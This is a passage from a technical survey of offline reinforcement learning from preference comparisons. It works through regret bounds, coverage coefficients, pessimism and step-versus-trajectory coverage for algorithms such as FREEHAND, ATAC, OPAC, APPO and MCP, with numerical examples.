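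Restricting the class of candidates can make the coefficient much smaller than this. Suppose responses A, B and C have probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 under the behaviour distribution μ and true rewards 0, 1 and 1.5, and let μ₀ = μ₁ = ν = μ. If the class allows any rewards, the coefficient of a policy that always gives response a is √((1/μ(a) − 1)/2). If the learner instead knows the rewards' proportions, 0 : 1 : 1.5, but not their scale, comparisons of A with B determine the scale and therefore also the reward of C.

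| Comparator | Square root of density ratio | Coefficient, any rewards | Coefficient, only scale unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour distribution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Always B | 1.60 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Always C | 10 | 7.04 | 1.55 |

The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the coefficient, so restricting the class means that matching always-C takes about one-twentieth as many comparisons. The restriction also makes N smaller, which reduces the number further. The coefficient would stay finite even if C never appeared in the data. For linear rewards in general, the coefficient is no larger than the coverage term in the bound of Zhu and colleagues.

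The behaviour distribution is also the reference here, so the two terms in the numerator cancel and its coefficient is zero. This holds for any class of rewards and any amount of data.

### Proof of the regret bound

The first step is to show that the true reward r* stays in the confidence set. Each candidate r has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability r gives to the labels divided by the probability r* gives to them. For any fixed r, this ratio has an expected value of 1 because r's probabilities for the two possible labels add up to 1. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds N/δ with probability at most δ/N. By a union bound over the N candidates, the probability that any of their ratios exceeds N/δ is at most δ.

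Next, every candidate in the set must be nearly right about the recorded pairs. A standard result on maximum likelihood shows that its predicted preference probabilities have a mean squared error of order log(N/δ)/n. The factor κ from the earlier bounds converts this into an error in reward gaps. With probability at least 1 − δ, after adjusting constants, the root-mean-square error is at most

ε = κ √(c log(N/δ)/n).

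The conversion magnifies errors most where the preference curve is flattest. With the logistic curve, an error of 0.001 in a predicted probability corresponds to an error of about 0.004 in the reward gap when the two rewards are equal, and about 0.15 when they differ by 5. The theorem uses the slope at the flattest point in the permitted range, even if few recorded pairs have reward gaps that large. Zhan and colleagues note that κ grows like e^(r_max), so in tasks where the total reward grows with the number of steps H, the bound can grow exponentially in H.

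The rest follows the argument for linear rewards. Since r* is in the set and π̂ has the highest worst-case value,

J(π̂) − J(ν) ≥ W(π̂) ≥ W(comparator).

The regret is therefore at most J(comparator) − J(ν) − W(comparator), the amount by which the worst candidate undervalues the comparator relative to the reference. That is the numerator of the coverage coefficient for this candidate. It is at most C(comparator) times the candidate's error on the data, so

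J(comparator) − J(π̂) ≤ C(comparator) × ε.

Realizability enters only in the first step, but without it the first inequality in the chain can fail, and nothing after it is safe.

### When the learner must also estimate transitions

A language model's next state is just the text so far plus the new word, so its transitions are known. A robot's usually aren't. For such tasks, Zhan and colleagues also fit the probabilities of the next state at each step, using all 2n recorded trajectories. They keep every transition model that fits nearly as well as the best one, and the learner then takes the worst case over rewards and transitions together. The regret bound gains a second term,

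H r_max C_P √(c log(H N_P/δ)/n),

where N_P is the size of the largest class of transition models. The coefficient C_P compares the average error in next-state probabilities along the comparator's path with the root-mean-square error on the recorded steps.

The factor H comes from replacing the true transitions with the modelled ones one step at a time. Each replacement changes the expected reward by at most r_max times the error at that step. For the transition term to be small, the data therefore need to cover only the individual state-action pairs that the comparator visits, even when the reward depends on the whole trajectory. The reward term still depends on coverage of trajectories, and Zhan and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that this dependence is unavoidable in general.

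### One run competes with every comparator

None of FREEHAND's steps mentions a comparator. The slack depends on the size of the class and the failure probability, and the proof requires only that the true reward stay in the set and that every other candidate in the set be accurate on the data. When both conditions hold, the regret bound holds for every policy simultaneously:

J(π̂) ≥ max over π of [J(π) − C(π) ε].

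Zhan and colleagues state their theorem for one target policy, but their proof gives a guarantee against every covered policy at once, with the same failure probability. The developer doesn't need to know which policies the data cover or choose one as a target.

In the three-response example with any rewards allowed, the guaranteed values are as follows.

| Comparator | True value | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 |
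|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour distribution | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Always B | 1 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Always C | 1.5 | −5.54 | −2.02 | 0.80 | 1.15 |

The learned policy's value is at least the highest number in each column. The comparator that gives the best guarantee changes from the behaviour distribution to always-B and then to always-C as the error shrinks, although the algorithm stays the same. Reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.05 takes 100 times as many comparisons. Mixtures can give slightly higher guarantees than the policies in the table. At ε = 0.1, a policy that gives C 15% of the time and B otherwise raises the guarantee from 0.91 to 0.95.

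A guarantee of this kind depends on evaluating every policy, which FREEHAND can do because a reward function and the transitions together determine any policy's value. Knowing only about optimal play is much weaker. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, study numerical rewards when the learner has a class of functions that contains Q*, the value of each action followed by optimal play. They construct problems in which the class has four functions, the data cover the optimal policy, and a standard condition called Bellman completeness holds. The number of samples needed to approach the optimal policy can still grow without limit as the number of states grows and the gap between the best and second-best actions shrinks.

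Zhan and colleagues' variant for comparisons of single actions has a narrower guarantee, with a regret bound against the optimal policy alone. In that setting the judge compares two actions in the same state by their Q* values, so the labels concern only optimal play. The learner estimates how far each action falls short of the best one and then acts greedily. The greedy rule is safe here because the coverage condition requires that, in the states the optimal policy visits, one of the two distributions of compared actions covers the optimal action and the other covers every available action. This condition may be realistic if the developer controls which actions the judge compares.

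This variant can also learn faster. If the best action always beats the others by a fixed margin, halving the regret takes about twice as many comparisons instead of four times as many. κ also depends on the largest shortfall of a single action, which can be much smaller than the largest total reward in a long task.

### When the learned policy surpasses the data

As before, a bound against a better comparator can prove that π̂ surpasses the behaviour distribution. Subtracting the reference value from the guarantee gives

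J(π̂) − J(ν) ≥ max over π of [J(π) − J(ν) − C(π) ε].

The right-hand side is never negative, because choosing π = ν gives zero. It is positive whenever some policy's advantage over the reference exceeds that policy's coverage penalty.

Such a policy can exist even though all the data come from the behaviour distribution, because that distribution's value averages over good and bad behaviour, and a policy that repeats only the better part scores above the average. For a single prompt with any rewards allowed, the guarantee exceeds the behaviour distribution's value exactly when ε is below √2 times the standard deviation of the true reward under μ, which is about 0.70 in the example. If all the recorded responses were equally good, no policy confined to them could do better, however many comparisons the learner had. In tasks with several steps, chance also limits the improvement, since no policy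 can ensure that a trajectory that turned out well by luck will happen again.

### Safe policy improvement

Taking the reference as the comparator gives safe policy improvement directly. The difference J_r(ν) − J_r(ν) is zero for every candidate r, so W(ν) = 0. The learner chose π̂ to maximize W, so W(π̂) is at least zero. If the true reward is in the confidence set, it follows that

J(π̂) ≥ J(ν).

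This argument doesn't require the other candidates to be accurate, so it doesn't depend on κ or the number of comparisons. With only ten comparisons, however, the learner may do no more than reproduce ν.

It requires the learner to be able to reproduce ν and compute its expected reward under each candidate. Zhan and colleagues suggest estimating this expected reward from the recorded trajectories, which adds an error of order √(log(1/δ)/n). If the learner must also estimate transitions, the reward term in the bound still vanishes but the transition term remains. When both trajectories in each pair come from μ, C_P is at most 1 for this comparator, so the remaining error is of order H r_max/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

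Realizability matters more than either of these. Suppose the learner again assumes that rewards are in the proportions 0 : 1 : 1.5, but the true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, so C is the worst response. Nearly all informative comparisons are between A and B, and they favour a positive scale. Once the data rule out zero and negative scales, every remaining candidate ranks C first. Pessimism protects against uncertainty among the candidates but not against an error they all share, so the pessimistic policy always gives C. Its value is −1, compared with 0.38 for the behaviour distribution. More data doesn't fix this, because the best-fitting scale settles near 0.88, which is still positive.

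Zhan and colleagues recommend using μ₁ or μ₀ as the reference ν, so that the learned policy is at least as good as the data. If ν were any other known distribution, the learned policy would be at least as good as that distribution, whether or not the data cover it. But a poor choice of ν weakens the guarantees against other comparators. In the three-response example, setting ν to always-C would raise the coefficient of always-B from 0.88 to 7.16.

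When the system now in operation didn't produce the data, a reference policy other than the one that did can still be useful. For numerical rewards, *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that its learned policy is no worse than a chosen reference policy over a known range of settings, whether or not the reference policy collected the data.

### Relative pessimism with numerical rewards

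Cheng and colleagues had introduced the same kind of subtraction for numerical rewards the year before, under the name relative pessimism. Their algorithm, ATAC, trains a policy against a critic, a function f(s, a) that estimates the value of taking action a in state s. For each policy π, the critic minimizes

E_μ[f(s, π) − f(s, a)] + β × (Bellman error of f),

where f(s, π) is the average of f over the actions that π would take. The first term estimates how much π gains over the recorded actions. The Bellman error measures how far f disagrees with the recorded rewards and transitions, and β sets the weight of that disagreement. The policy then maximizes the first term.

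The true value function of π has no Bellman error, so the critic's estimate of the gain can't exceed the true gain. The estimated gain of the behaviour policy is zero for every f. So the learned policy is no worse than the behaviour policy for any β ≥ 0, provided the critic's class contains the true value functions and the policy class contains the behaviour policy. At β = 0 the method doesn't use the rewards and imitates the data.

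Cheng and colleagues wanted this property because a developer has no reliable way to choose β from offline data. With relative pessimism, the developer can start at β = 0 and raise it gradually, testing each policy in use, without performing worse than the existing system. Absolute pessimism, which maximizes the worst-case value of J(π) itself, improves on the behaviour policy only if β is well chosen. On one dataset from a simulated hopping robot, ATAC beat the behaviour policy for values of β from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute version did so only for a narrow range. On a mixed dataset for another simulated robot, the behaviour policy scored 64.3, ATAC 94.8 and the absolute version 39.7, even though Cheng and colleagues tuned β separately for each method.

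Zhan and colleagues call the similarity to their own subtraction "superficial" because subtracting is an optional way to make the method robust when rewards are numerical, but necessary when learning from preferences. Yet safe policy improvement follows for the same reason in both cases, which is that the reference's worst-case value relative to itself is exactly zero. Their remark that a zero coefficient is unique to preference feedback therefore seems too strong. The zero comes from the subtraction, and ATAC's estimate is exact at the behaviour policy in the same way.

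With n samples, the error in ATAC's guarantee against the behaviour policy shrinks like 1/√n, as long as β grows no faster than √n. To compete with other covered policies, Cheng and colleagues set β proportional to n^(2/3), and the errors in both guarantees then shrink only like n^(−1/3).

The guarantee didn't carry over to every experiment. On datasets from human demonstrations and from policies trained to imitate them, neither ATAC nor any other offline algorithm tested improved on the behaviour policy, even with a well-tuned β. On one of these datasets, the behaviour policy scored 86.1 and ATAC scored 0.1. A neural network trained by gradient descent may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions about the critic's class or about how well the policy is optimized.

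Ren and Xie combine relative pessimism with preference data. Their critic jointly chooses a value function and a reward for each step, minimizing the estimated gain over the recorded actions plus penalties for Bellman error and poor fit to the labels. The penalty for poor fit replaces FREEHAND's confidence set.

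## Coverage of whole trajectories or of single steps

FREEHAND's regret bound depends on how well the data cover the comparator's whole trajectories. When a dataset records a reward after every step, coverage of single steps is enough, which is a much weaker requirement in long tasks. Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether step coverage is also enough for comparisons of whole trajectories, but their theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about how the recorded behaviour arose. Zhan and colleagues prove that step coverage is not enough, even when a trajectory's reward is a sum of step rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that feedback on whole trajectories is nearly as useful as feedback on steps, and Ren and Xie derive a regret bound for comparisons that needs only step coverage of the comparator.

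### How far apart the two measures can be

Let d_h(s, a) be the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h, and let μ_h(s, a) be the same probability for the data. The step coefficient is

C_step(π) = max over h, s and a of d_h(s, a)/μ_h(s, a).

The trajectory coefficient C_traj(π) is the largest ratio π(τ)/μ(τ) over whole trajectories.

For any C ≥ 1 and any number of steps H, Zhan and colleagues construct a task in which C_step = C and C_traj = C^H. In the simplest case, the comparator always takes action a, and the data come from a policy that picks a or b with equal probability at every step. Since a has probability 1/2 at each step, C_step = 2. With ten steps, the trajectory consisting only of a's has probability 1/1,024, so C_traj = 1,024. A dataset of 1,000 pairs of trajectories would contain that trajectory about twice, but it would contain a about 1,000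 times at each step. With 30 steps, C_step is still 2 and C_traj exceeds a billion.

### A dataset that never reveals the better action

The lower bound of Zhan and colleagues uses data that look well covered step by step but contain no information about which action is better. In a two-step version with a single state, half of the recorded trajectories have action a followed by b, and the other half have b followed by a. Either a earns one point each time and b earns nothing, or the reverse.

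| Trajectory | Share of the data | Total if a earns the point | Total if b earns the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| b, a | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| a, a | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| b, b | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both actions appear half the time at each step, so always-a and always-b have a step coefficient of 2. But every recorded trajectory has a total reward of 1 under both reward functions. A Bradley–Terry judge therefore picks at random in every comparison, and a learner cannot distinguish the two reward functions from any number of comparisons. A policy that takes a k times on average earns k points in one case and 2 − k in the other. The optimal policy for each case earns 2, so any policy has regret of at least 1 in at least one case.

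In the full theorem, for every C > 1 and H ≥ 2, any learner has expected regret of at least a constant times min(C − 1, 1) on some problem with a step coefficient of at most C. This bound doesn't depend on the number of comparisons n. When C is below 2, the construction confines the difficulty to a starting state that occurs with probability C − 1, so the unavoidable regret shrinks as C approaches 1.

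If the dataset recorded a reward after each step, one trajectory would show which action earns the point. For data of this kind, feedback on whole trajectories is weaker than feedback on steps.

Zhan and colleagues prove another lower bound on regret, of order min(C − 1, √((C − 1)/n)), for problems with a trajectory coefficient of at most C. For large n, this nearly matches FREEHAND's dependence on C_traj and n. But when C ≥ 2, the data in their construction contain only two trajectories, all a's or all b's, so the step coefficient is also C. The result confirms that learning gets harder as coverage gets worse, but it doesn't show which kind of coverage matters.

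### Why step coverage can be enough

Jia and colleagues begin with a simpler kind of feedback, in which each recorded trajectory carries its exact total reward, a number between 0 and 1. The learner fits a reward r̂ for single steps by least squares, so that the sums of r̂ match the recorded totals. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π then satisfies

|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ c H^(3/2) √(C_step(π) log(N/δ)/n),

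where J_r̂(π) is the value of π under the fitted reward, N is the number of candidate reward functions and c is an unspecified constant. A learner can fit r̂ on half of the data, use it to label every step in the other half, and then run any offline algorithm that expects step rewards. Jia and colleagues were interested in whether developers need to pay people to grade each step of a language model's reasoning. Their answer is that grades for the final outcome carry enough information, up to a polynomial factor in H.

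The difficulty is that a fitted reward can match the totals and still be wrong at every step, if the errors cancel. Let f(τ) be the sum of the errors r* − r̂ along a trajectory. The Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma, the main technical result of Jia and colleagues, limits the error under a new policy:

E_π[f(τ)²] ≤ c H³ C_step(π) E_μ[f(τ)²].

The lemma assumes that the data come from a Markov policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone. Given the state at step h, what happens before it is then independent of what happens after it. If the earlier error varies a lot among recorded trajectories that pass through that state, the later error can't cancel that variation, so the total error varies too. Therefore, if the total is nearly always small, then at almost every state that appears often in the data, the earlier error must be close to some fixed number and the later error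 close to its negative.

We call such a state good and any other state bad. Bad states are rare in the data, and π reaches them at most C_step times as often as the data does, so the probability that π meets a bad state within H steps is at most H C_step times a small number. Along a trajectory of good states, the error at each step is close to the change in the fixed number from one state to the next. These changes cancel when summed, so the total error is small. The coverage penalty therefore adds across steps instead of multiplying.

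The constants in this proof are large. The probability that the total error of π exceeds a level η is at most 33 H C_step times the probability that the error on the data exceeds η/(15H). Integrating this bound gives a factor of 7,425 H³ C_step. For the ten-step coin-tossing data, that factor is about 15 million, compared with a trajectory coefficient of 1,024. The new factor is smaller only when there are at least 29 steps.

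Ren and Xie use a sharper version, which they credit to Yuan and colleagues (2025):

(E_π[f(τ)])² ≤ H C_step(π) E_μ[f(τ)²].

It limits the average error under π, not the mean squared error, but a regret bound needs only the average. A short argument shows where the factor H comes from. Let M be the average total error under μ. Let A_h(s, a) be the change in expected total error when action a replaces μ's usual choice in state s at step h and μ chooses all later actions. When μ is Markov, these changes are uncorrelated across steps, so

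E_μ[f(τ)²] ≥ M² + Σ E_μ[A_h²], while E_π[f(τ)] = M + Σ E_π[A_h].

Each E_π[A_h] is at most √(C_step E_μ[A_h²]), and squaring the sum of H such terms introduces a factor of about H. For the ten-step coin-tossing data, the bound is 20 and the true worst case is 11.

### Which assumption makes the difference

In the two-step dataset, the second action depends on the first, but the state doesn't record the first, so no Markov policy could have produced the data. Suppose the learner credits b with the point when a earns it. The error at the first step is then +1 or −1, and the second step always cancels it. The independence in the lemma's proof rules this out. Adding the first action to the state would make the data Markov, but the data would then contain only b in the state that follows a, so always-a would have an infinite step coefficient.

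Zhan and colleagues also allow the two trajectories in a pair to come from different distributions, μ₀ and μ₁, and require only μ₀ to cover the comparator. Jia and colleagues, like Ren and Xie, draw both trajectories from the same policy. This difference doesn't explain the disagreement, because the lower-bound construction also draws both from a single distribution.

Moreover, a step guarantee survives when only μ₀ covers the comparator. Let e(τ) be a candidate reward's total error and m its average under μ₁. Since the two trajectories in a pair are independent, the candidate's mean squared error on recorded pairs is at least the average of (e(τ) − m)² under μ₀. Now apply the sharper lemma to e − m, spreading the constant m evenly over the H steps. If rewards are sums over steps, μ₀ is Markov and μ₁ is the reference distribution, FREEHAND's coverage coefficient is at most √(H C_step). Its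 regret bound then has order

κ √(H C_step(comparator) log(N/δ)/n),

without any change to the algorithm. For the ten-step coin-tossing data, with μ₀ = μ₁, the square of the coefficient is 5 if rewards are sums and about 512 if they can be any function of the trajectory. Knowing that rewards add up therefore reduces the number of comparisons needed to about a hundredth.

The additive reward is also necessary. In a further construction by Zhan and colleagues, the data come from independent choices at each step, so they are Markov. One special trajectory has a reward slightly above or below 1/2, and all the others have exactly 1/2. Only pairs that contain the special trajectory are informative, which is about one pair in 512 in the ten-step coin-tossing case. The number of comparisons needed grows like C^H.

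| Reward | Data from one Markov policy | Actions correlated across steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of step rewards | Step coverage suffices, at a polynomial cost in H | Regret may never shrink |
| Any function of the trajectory | Comparisons needed may grow like C^H | Regret may never shrink |

The guarantee under single-step coverage needs both additive rewards and data from a Markov policy. Zhan and colleagues write that single-step coverage is insufficient without further assumptions, "such as on the reward structure", but their two-action example shows that a reward assumption alone isn't enough.

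The assumption about the data is easy to violate. Pooling data from two Markov policies, one that plays a then b and one that plays b then a, produces exactly the uninformative dataset. A person who remembers earlier moves may also produce correlated actions. Filtering can violate the assumption too: if a Markov policy chooses a or b with equal probability at each of two steps and the developer discards the best and worst trajectories, only (a, b) and (b, a) remain.

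Pooled data are still safe if one of the policies covers the comparator well by itself. When a Markov policy with step coefficient C supplies a share w of the trajectories, the lemma holds for the whole dataset with C/w in place of C.

### When every step must succeed

Ren and Xie give a more natural example of a reward that isn't a sum. A trajectory is worth 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, like a proof that a single mistake invalidates. They prove that, even with deterministic transitions and a step coefficient of at most 2, any learner has a worst-case expected regret of at least

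(1/4)(1 − n × 2^(1−H)).

To bring this below 1/8, the learner needs more than 2^(H−2) trajectories. That is 256 for ten steps, but about 268 million for 30.

A combination lock with H dials, each with two positions, illustrates the theorem. If each trajectory in the dataset tries a random combination, it opens the lock with probability 2^(−H), and each failure rules out only one combination. If the dataset also recorded whether each dial was set correctly, a single trajectory would reveal the whole code. The theorem is about success labels, but it also applies to comparisons. A learner that knows which trajectories succeeded could generate Bradley–Terry labels for pairs of them, so the comparisons can't contain more information than the success labels.

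This is a worst case in which the data almost never contain a success. A behaviour policy that often succeeds would produce much more informative outcomes. Ren and Xie also identify rules for combining step rewards under which learning takes only polynomially many trajectories. Their bound uses two coefficients, one for how well the outcomes preserve differences between step rewards and one for how well the value function updates do. Ordinary sums need a separate theorem because the outcome coefficient can be infinite for them. Moving a constant from one step's reward to another's leaves every total unchanged.

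### From totals to comparisons

Jia and colleagues extend their result to Bradley–Terry comparisons by replacing least squares with maximum likelihood. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and V and a single Markov policy produced both trajectories in each pair. For any policies π and π′, the average error in the predicted reward gap between their trajectories is at most of order

H^(3/2) V e^(2V) √(max(C_step(π), C_step(π′))/n),

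up to logarithmic factors. The factor V e^(2V) is about 7 when V = 1 and about 5 billion when V = 10. Jia and colleagues regard exponential growth in the reward range as a property of the Bradley–Terry model, not a weakness of their proof.

To get a regret bound from this, they take π to be the greedy policy and π′ the optimal one. The bound then depends on step coverage of both policies, so a guarantee needs all-policy coverage, as it did with linear rewards. For totals, they adapt the algorithm from *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* in an appendix and show that single-policy coverage is enough if the learner is pessimistic.

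They prove a similar bound for direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. This bound measures regret with a penalty for departing from the reference policy, and it assumes deterministic transitions and step coverage of every policy in the class. It also assumes that every policy in the class gives each trajectory a probability within a factor of e^(V/b) of its probability under the reference policy, where b is the weight of the penalty. With V = 1 and b = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. The result therefore still assumes trajectory coverage, although the regret bound contains only the step coefficient.

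Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between trajectory and step coverage mostly disappears for language models that write one token at a time. The state is all the text so far, so the last state and action make up the whole response, and C_step equals C_traj. Such data are Markov by definition, but this doesn't improve coverage. Measuring coverage by step does help in tasks where different histories lead to the same state, as when a robot reaches the same position by different routes.

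### A pessimistic algorithm with step coverage

Ren and Xie avoid all-policy coverage with an algorithm called OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic). It starts with a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random and repeats two updates K times:

1. The critic chooses a step reward r and a value function f by relative pessimism, with the same weight β on the Bellman error and on the misfit between r and the labels.
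2. The actor multiplies the probability of each action by e^(f(s, a)/η), where η sets the size of the update, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

At the end, OPAC picks one of the K policies at random and follows it for a whole episode. The misfit is the squared error for recorded totals and the logistic loss for comparisons. With comparisons, the other terms use all 2n trajectories from the pairs, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

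With step rewards between 0 and 1, the regret bound for totals is of order

H² √(C_step(comparator)/n) + H²/√K,

up to logarithmic factors. The reward class must contain the true reward. The class of value functions must also contain the value function of every policy and be closed under Bellman updates for every candidate reward, or else the bound gains approximation terms. The proof works for any comparator in the policy class.

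The proof splits the regret into the critic's Bellman error, the actor's shortfall against the comparator, the error in the critic's estimated gain and the error in the fitted reward. Observing the reward at each step would remove only the reward error, and Ren and Xie apply the sharper lemma to this term. As with FREEHAND, pessimism makes the bound independent of how well the data cover the learned policy.

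A practical weakness is that the best choice of β depends on C_step, which is unknown. Apart from the actor's term, the proof bounds regret by roughly H C_step/β + β H³/n, which is smallest when β is proportional to √(C_step n)/H. Setting β to √n/H doesn't require C_step, but the bound then grows in proportion to C_step instead of its square root.

For comparisons, the leading term has the same form, times a constant that depends on the judge. In Ren and Xie's model, the judge responds to γ times the difference in total reward, with γ fixed. As with κ, any constant that holds for total rewards up to H must grow exponentially in H, at least as fast as e^(γH/2). With H = 10 and γ = 1, it exceeds 100. If γ shrinks like 1/H, the exponential growth disappears, but the judge then barely reacts to any single step and the constant still grows with H. The bound for comparisons is therefore polynomial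 in H only if the judge's sensitivity falls as tasks get longer.

### What a single label per trajectory costs

Ren and Xie prove their lower bound of order H²/√n for noisy totals on a chain with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions. The noise in a total can be as large as H, so a learner with n trajectories can detect a difference between two actions only if it is larger than about H/√n. Missing a difference of that size at each of H steps leads to regret of about H²/√n. They prove no such lower bound for comparisons.

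Reaching an error of ε thus takes at least on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, whereas the known lower bound when step rewards are recorded is of order H³/ε². Ren and Xie conclude that replacing step rewards with a single total multiplies the number of trajectories needed by H, but the two lower bounds come from different problems. On the chain itself, step rewards with noise of order 1 would make differences of about 1/√n detectable, so order H²/ε² trajectories would be enough and the factor there is H².

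OPAC's upper bound matches this lower bound only if we also ignore logarithms of the sizes of the function classes. A reward class that allows either action to be better at each step has at least 2^H members, so the logarithm of its size is at least proportional to H. On such problems, the two bounds may still differ by a factor of about √H.

The powers of H in the two papers are not directly comparable, because Jia and colleagues limit the total reward to 1, while Ren and Xie allow it to reach H. Multiplying rewards by H also multiplies regret by H.

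| Result for totals | Labels | Bound as stated | Bound with totals up to H | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, fitted reward with any offline algorithm | Exact | H^(3/2) √(C_step/n) | H^(5/2) √(C_step/n) | Every policy in the class |
| Ren and Xie, OPAC | Noisy | H² √(C_step/n) | H² √(C_step/n) | The comparator |

On the same scale, OPAC's bound is smaller by a factor of √H, or about 3 for a ten-step task, although its labels are noisier. This rescaling doesn't work for comparisons, because multiplying the rewards by H also makes preference labels less random under the Bradley–Terry model.

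## Practical algorithms tested on simulated robots

FREEHAND's regret bound holds against every comparator at once, but its policy is very hard to compute when the reward model is a neural network. Two later algorithms, APPO and MCP, replace FREEHAND's confidence set with a penalty that works with ordinary neural-network training. The right weight for that penalty depends on the comparator, so a single run no longer gives the same guarantee against every covered policy.

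### From a confidence set to a penalty

FREEHAND has to find the worst-case reward in its confidence set for every policy it considers. A formula gives this reward when rewards are linear, but not when a neural network represents them. If the transitions are unknown, FREEHAND also has to search over transition models inside the search over rewards.

Kang and Oh (2025), who introduced APPO in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, drop the constraint. APPO fits r̂ by maximum likelihood and then looks for the policy that solves

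max over π of min over r of [J_r(π) − J_r(μ) + λE(r)].

E(r) is the average disagreement between r and r̂ about reward gaps,

E(r) = E|(r(τ⁰) − r(τ¹)) − (r̂(τ⁰) − r̂(τ¹))|, with both trajectories drawn from μ.

Kang and Oh describe this as a game in which the policy maximizes its advantage over the behaviour distribution and the reward model minimizes that advantage. The weight λ controls how far the reward model can move from r̂. At λ = 0 the labels do not constrain the reward model, so the policy can do no better than imitate the data. As λ grows, the solution approaches the greedy policy.

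Kang and Oh point out that penalizing the loss in likelihood, a more obvious choice, gives no guarantee without the right multiplier. To see why the absolute value helps, suppose a reward function that disagrees with r̂ by e on average can undervalue the comparator by up to Ce. With a penalty of λe, undervaluing the comparator never lowers the objective once λ exceeds C. With a penalty of λe², which is roughly how likelihood behaves, undervaluing the comparator can lower the objective whenever e is below C/λ. The worst-case reward then stays a fixed distance from r̂ unless λ grows with the data, as the corresponding weight in OPAC does.

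APPO alternates between the two sides of the game for T rounds. In each round it finds the worst-case reward for the current policy, then raises the probability of actions with high estimated value. At the end it picks one of the T policies at random.

Computing J_r(π) directly would require running π. APPO avoids this by searching over value functions f instead of rewards. Each f implies a step reward equal to f(s, a) minus the expected value of f at the next state under π. The advantage of π over μ is then the sum over steps of E_μ[f(s, π) − f(s, a)], the same quantity that ATAC uses. The learner can estimate it from recordings without labels. The penalty doesn't involve labels either, so m pairs of unlabelled trajectories can supplement the n comparisons.

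### APPO's assumptions and bound

Kang and Oh assume that rewards add up over steps and that the learner's classes contain the true rewards and transitions. The class of value functions must also contain the value function of every policy under every candidate reward. Finally, the optimal policy must have a finite trajectory density ratio C_traj, and λ must be larger than C_traj but of the same order. With A actions, the regret against the optimal policy is then at most of order

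C_traj κ √(H/n) + r_max H √(HT/m) + r_max H √(log A/T),

leaving out the logarithms of the class sizes. These terms come from the labels, from estimating the objective on recorded trajectories, and from stopping after T rounds. T appears in the middle term because each policy depends on all the earlier value functions, so extra rounds enlarge the set of policies the data must evaluate. As a result, halving the regret takes 4 times as many comparisons but 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories.

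In the worst case, the number of labelled comparisons APPO needs is proportional to the square of the density ratio, while the number FREEHAND needs is proportional to the ratio itself. Kang and Oh write that the two requirements match. The formulas look alike, but FREEHAND's coefficient is at most the square root of the ratio, whereas APPO's coefficient, C_traj, is the ratio itself.

The middle term contains no coverage coefficient, apparently because the proof omits the factor λ when bounding the penalty's sampling error. Restoring λ multiplies this term by C_traj, so poor coverage increases the number of both unlabelled trajectories and labels needed.

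Kang and Oh also conclude from the lower bound of Zhan and colleagues that trajectory coverage is essential. But Kang and Oh's setting has additive rewards and a Markov behaviour policy, and step coverage can be enough in that case. The tail bound of Jia and colleagues implies that the average absolute error under a policy is at most 495 H² C_step times the error under μ. A weight λ of 495 H² C_step would therefore suffice, instead of one above C_traj. For the coin-tossing data, where C_traj is 2^H, 495 H² C_step is smaller than C_traj when there are 19 or more steps.

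### Coverage for rewards and coverage for transitions

MCP, or model-based conservative planning, is the algorithm of Wang and Zhou. It allows rewards that depend on the whole trajectory, and it evaluates policies by simulating them in a learned model, so it needs no class of value functions. Its objective is

max over π of min over r and P of [J_{r,P}(π) − J_r(ν) + λ₁E₁(r) + λ₂E₂(P)],

where P is a candidate transition model and ν is a reference distribution, usually μ. E₁ is the same absolute difference as in APPO, averaged over the recorded pairs. E₂ compares the probabilities that P and the best-fitting model P̂ give to each next state in the recordings.

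The policy update has the same form as OPAC's. Its factor for each action is e^(ηQ), where η is the step size and Q is the expected total reward after that action in the current worst-case model. For a comparator π, Wang and Zhou state a regret bound with three parts:

| Part of the bound | Order, without logarithms of class sizes | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization | r_max √(log A/T) | More rounds |
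| Rewards | κ r_max C_R(π)/√n | More comparisons |
| Transitions | r_max H (C_P(π) + M_P)/√n | More recorded trajectories |

C_R(π) is the largest value, over candidate rewards, of the average absolute error in the reward gap between a trajectory of π and one from ν, divided by the average error in the gap on recorded pairs. C_P(π) is the corresponding ratio for errors in next-state probabilities, taken at the step where it is largest. When ν = μ, C_R is at most the density ratio over whole trajectories, and C_P is at most the density ratio over single states and actions.

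Suppose that in half of the recordings a robot reaches a drawer handle neatly and then slips, and in the other half it approaches clumsily but pulls firmly. If the state at the handle is the same in both, the recordings cover every step of a neat approach followed by a firm pull, so C_P is small for a policy that does both. But no recorded trajectory combines the two, so the trajectory density ratio is infinite. C_R is finite only if the reward class excludes every candidate that fits the comparisons but gives the combination the wrong reward.

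Preference labels affect only the reward part. Any recording that passes through a state provides evidence about transitions there, even if no one has compared it with another recording.

### A coefficient that depends on the algorithm

M_P is the same ratio as C_P, but computed for the policies and worst-case models that MCP generates during training, at the worst round and step. These policies include the learned policy, so the bound here depends on how well the data cover it, unlike the pessimistic bounds in earlier sections.

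M_P also includes the starting policy, which chooses actions uniformly at random. If the recordings omit some action in a state that random behaviour reaches, the worst-case model can predict anything after that action without penalty, and M_P can be infinite even though the data cover the comparator well. A finite bound may therefore require coverage of random behaviour, which for a robot could mean recording many useless or damaging movements.

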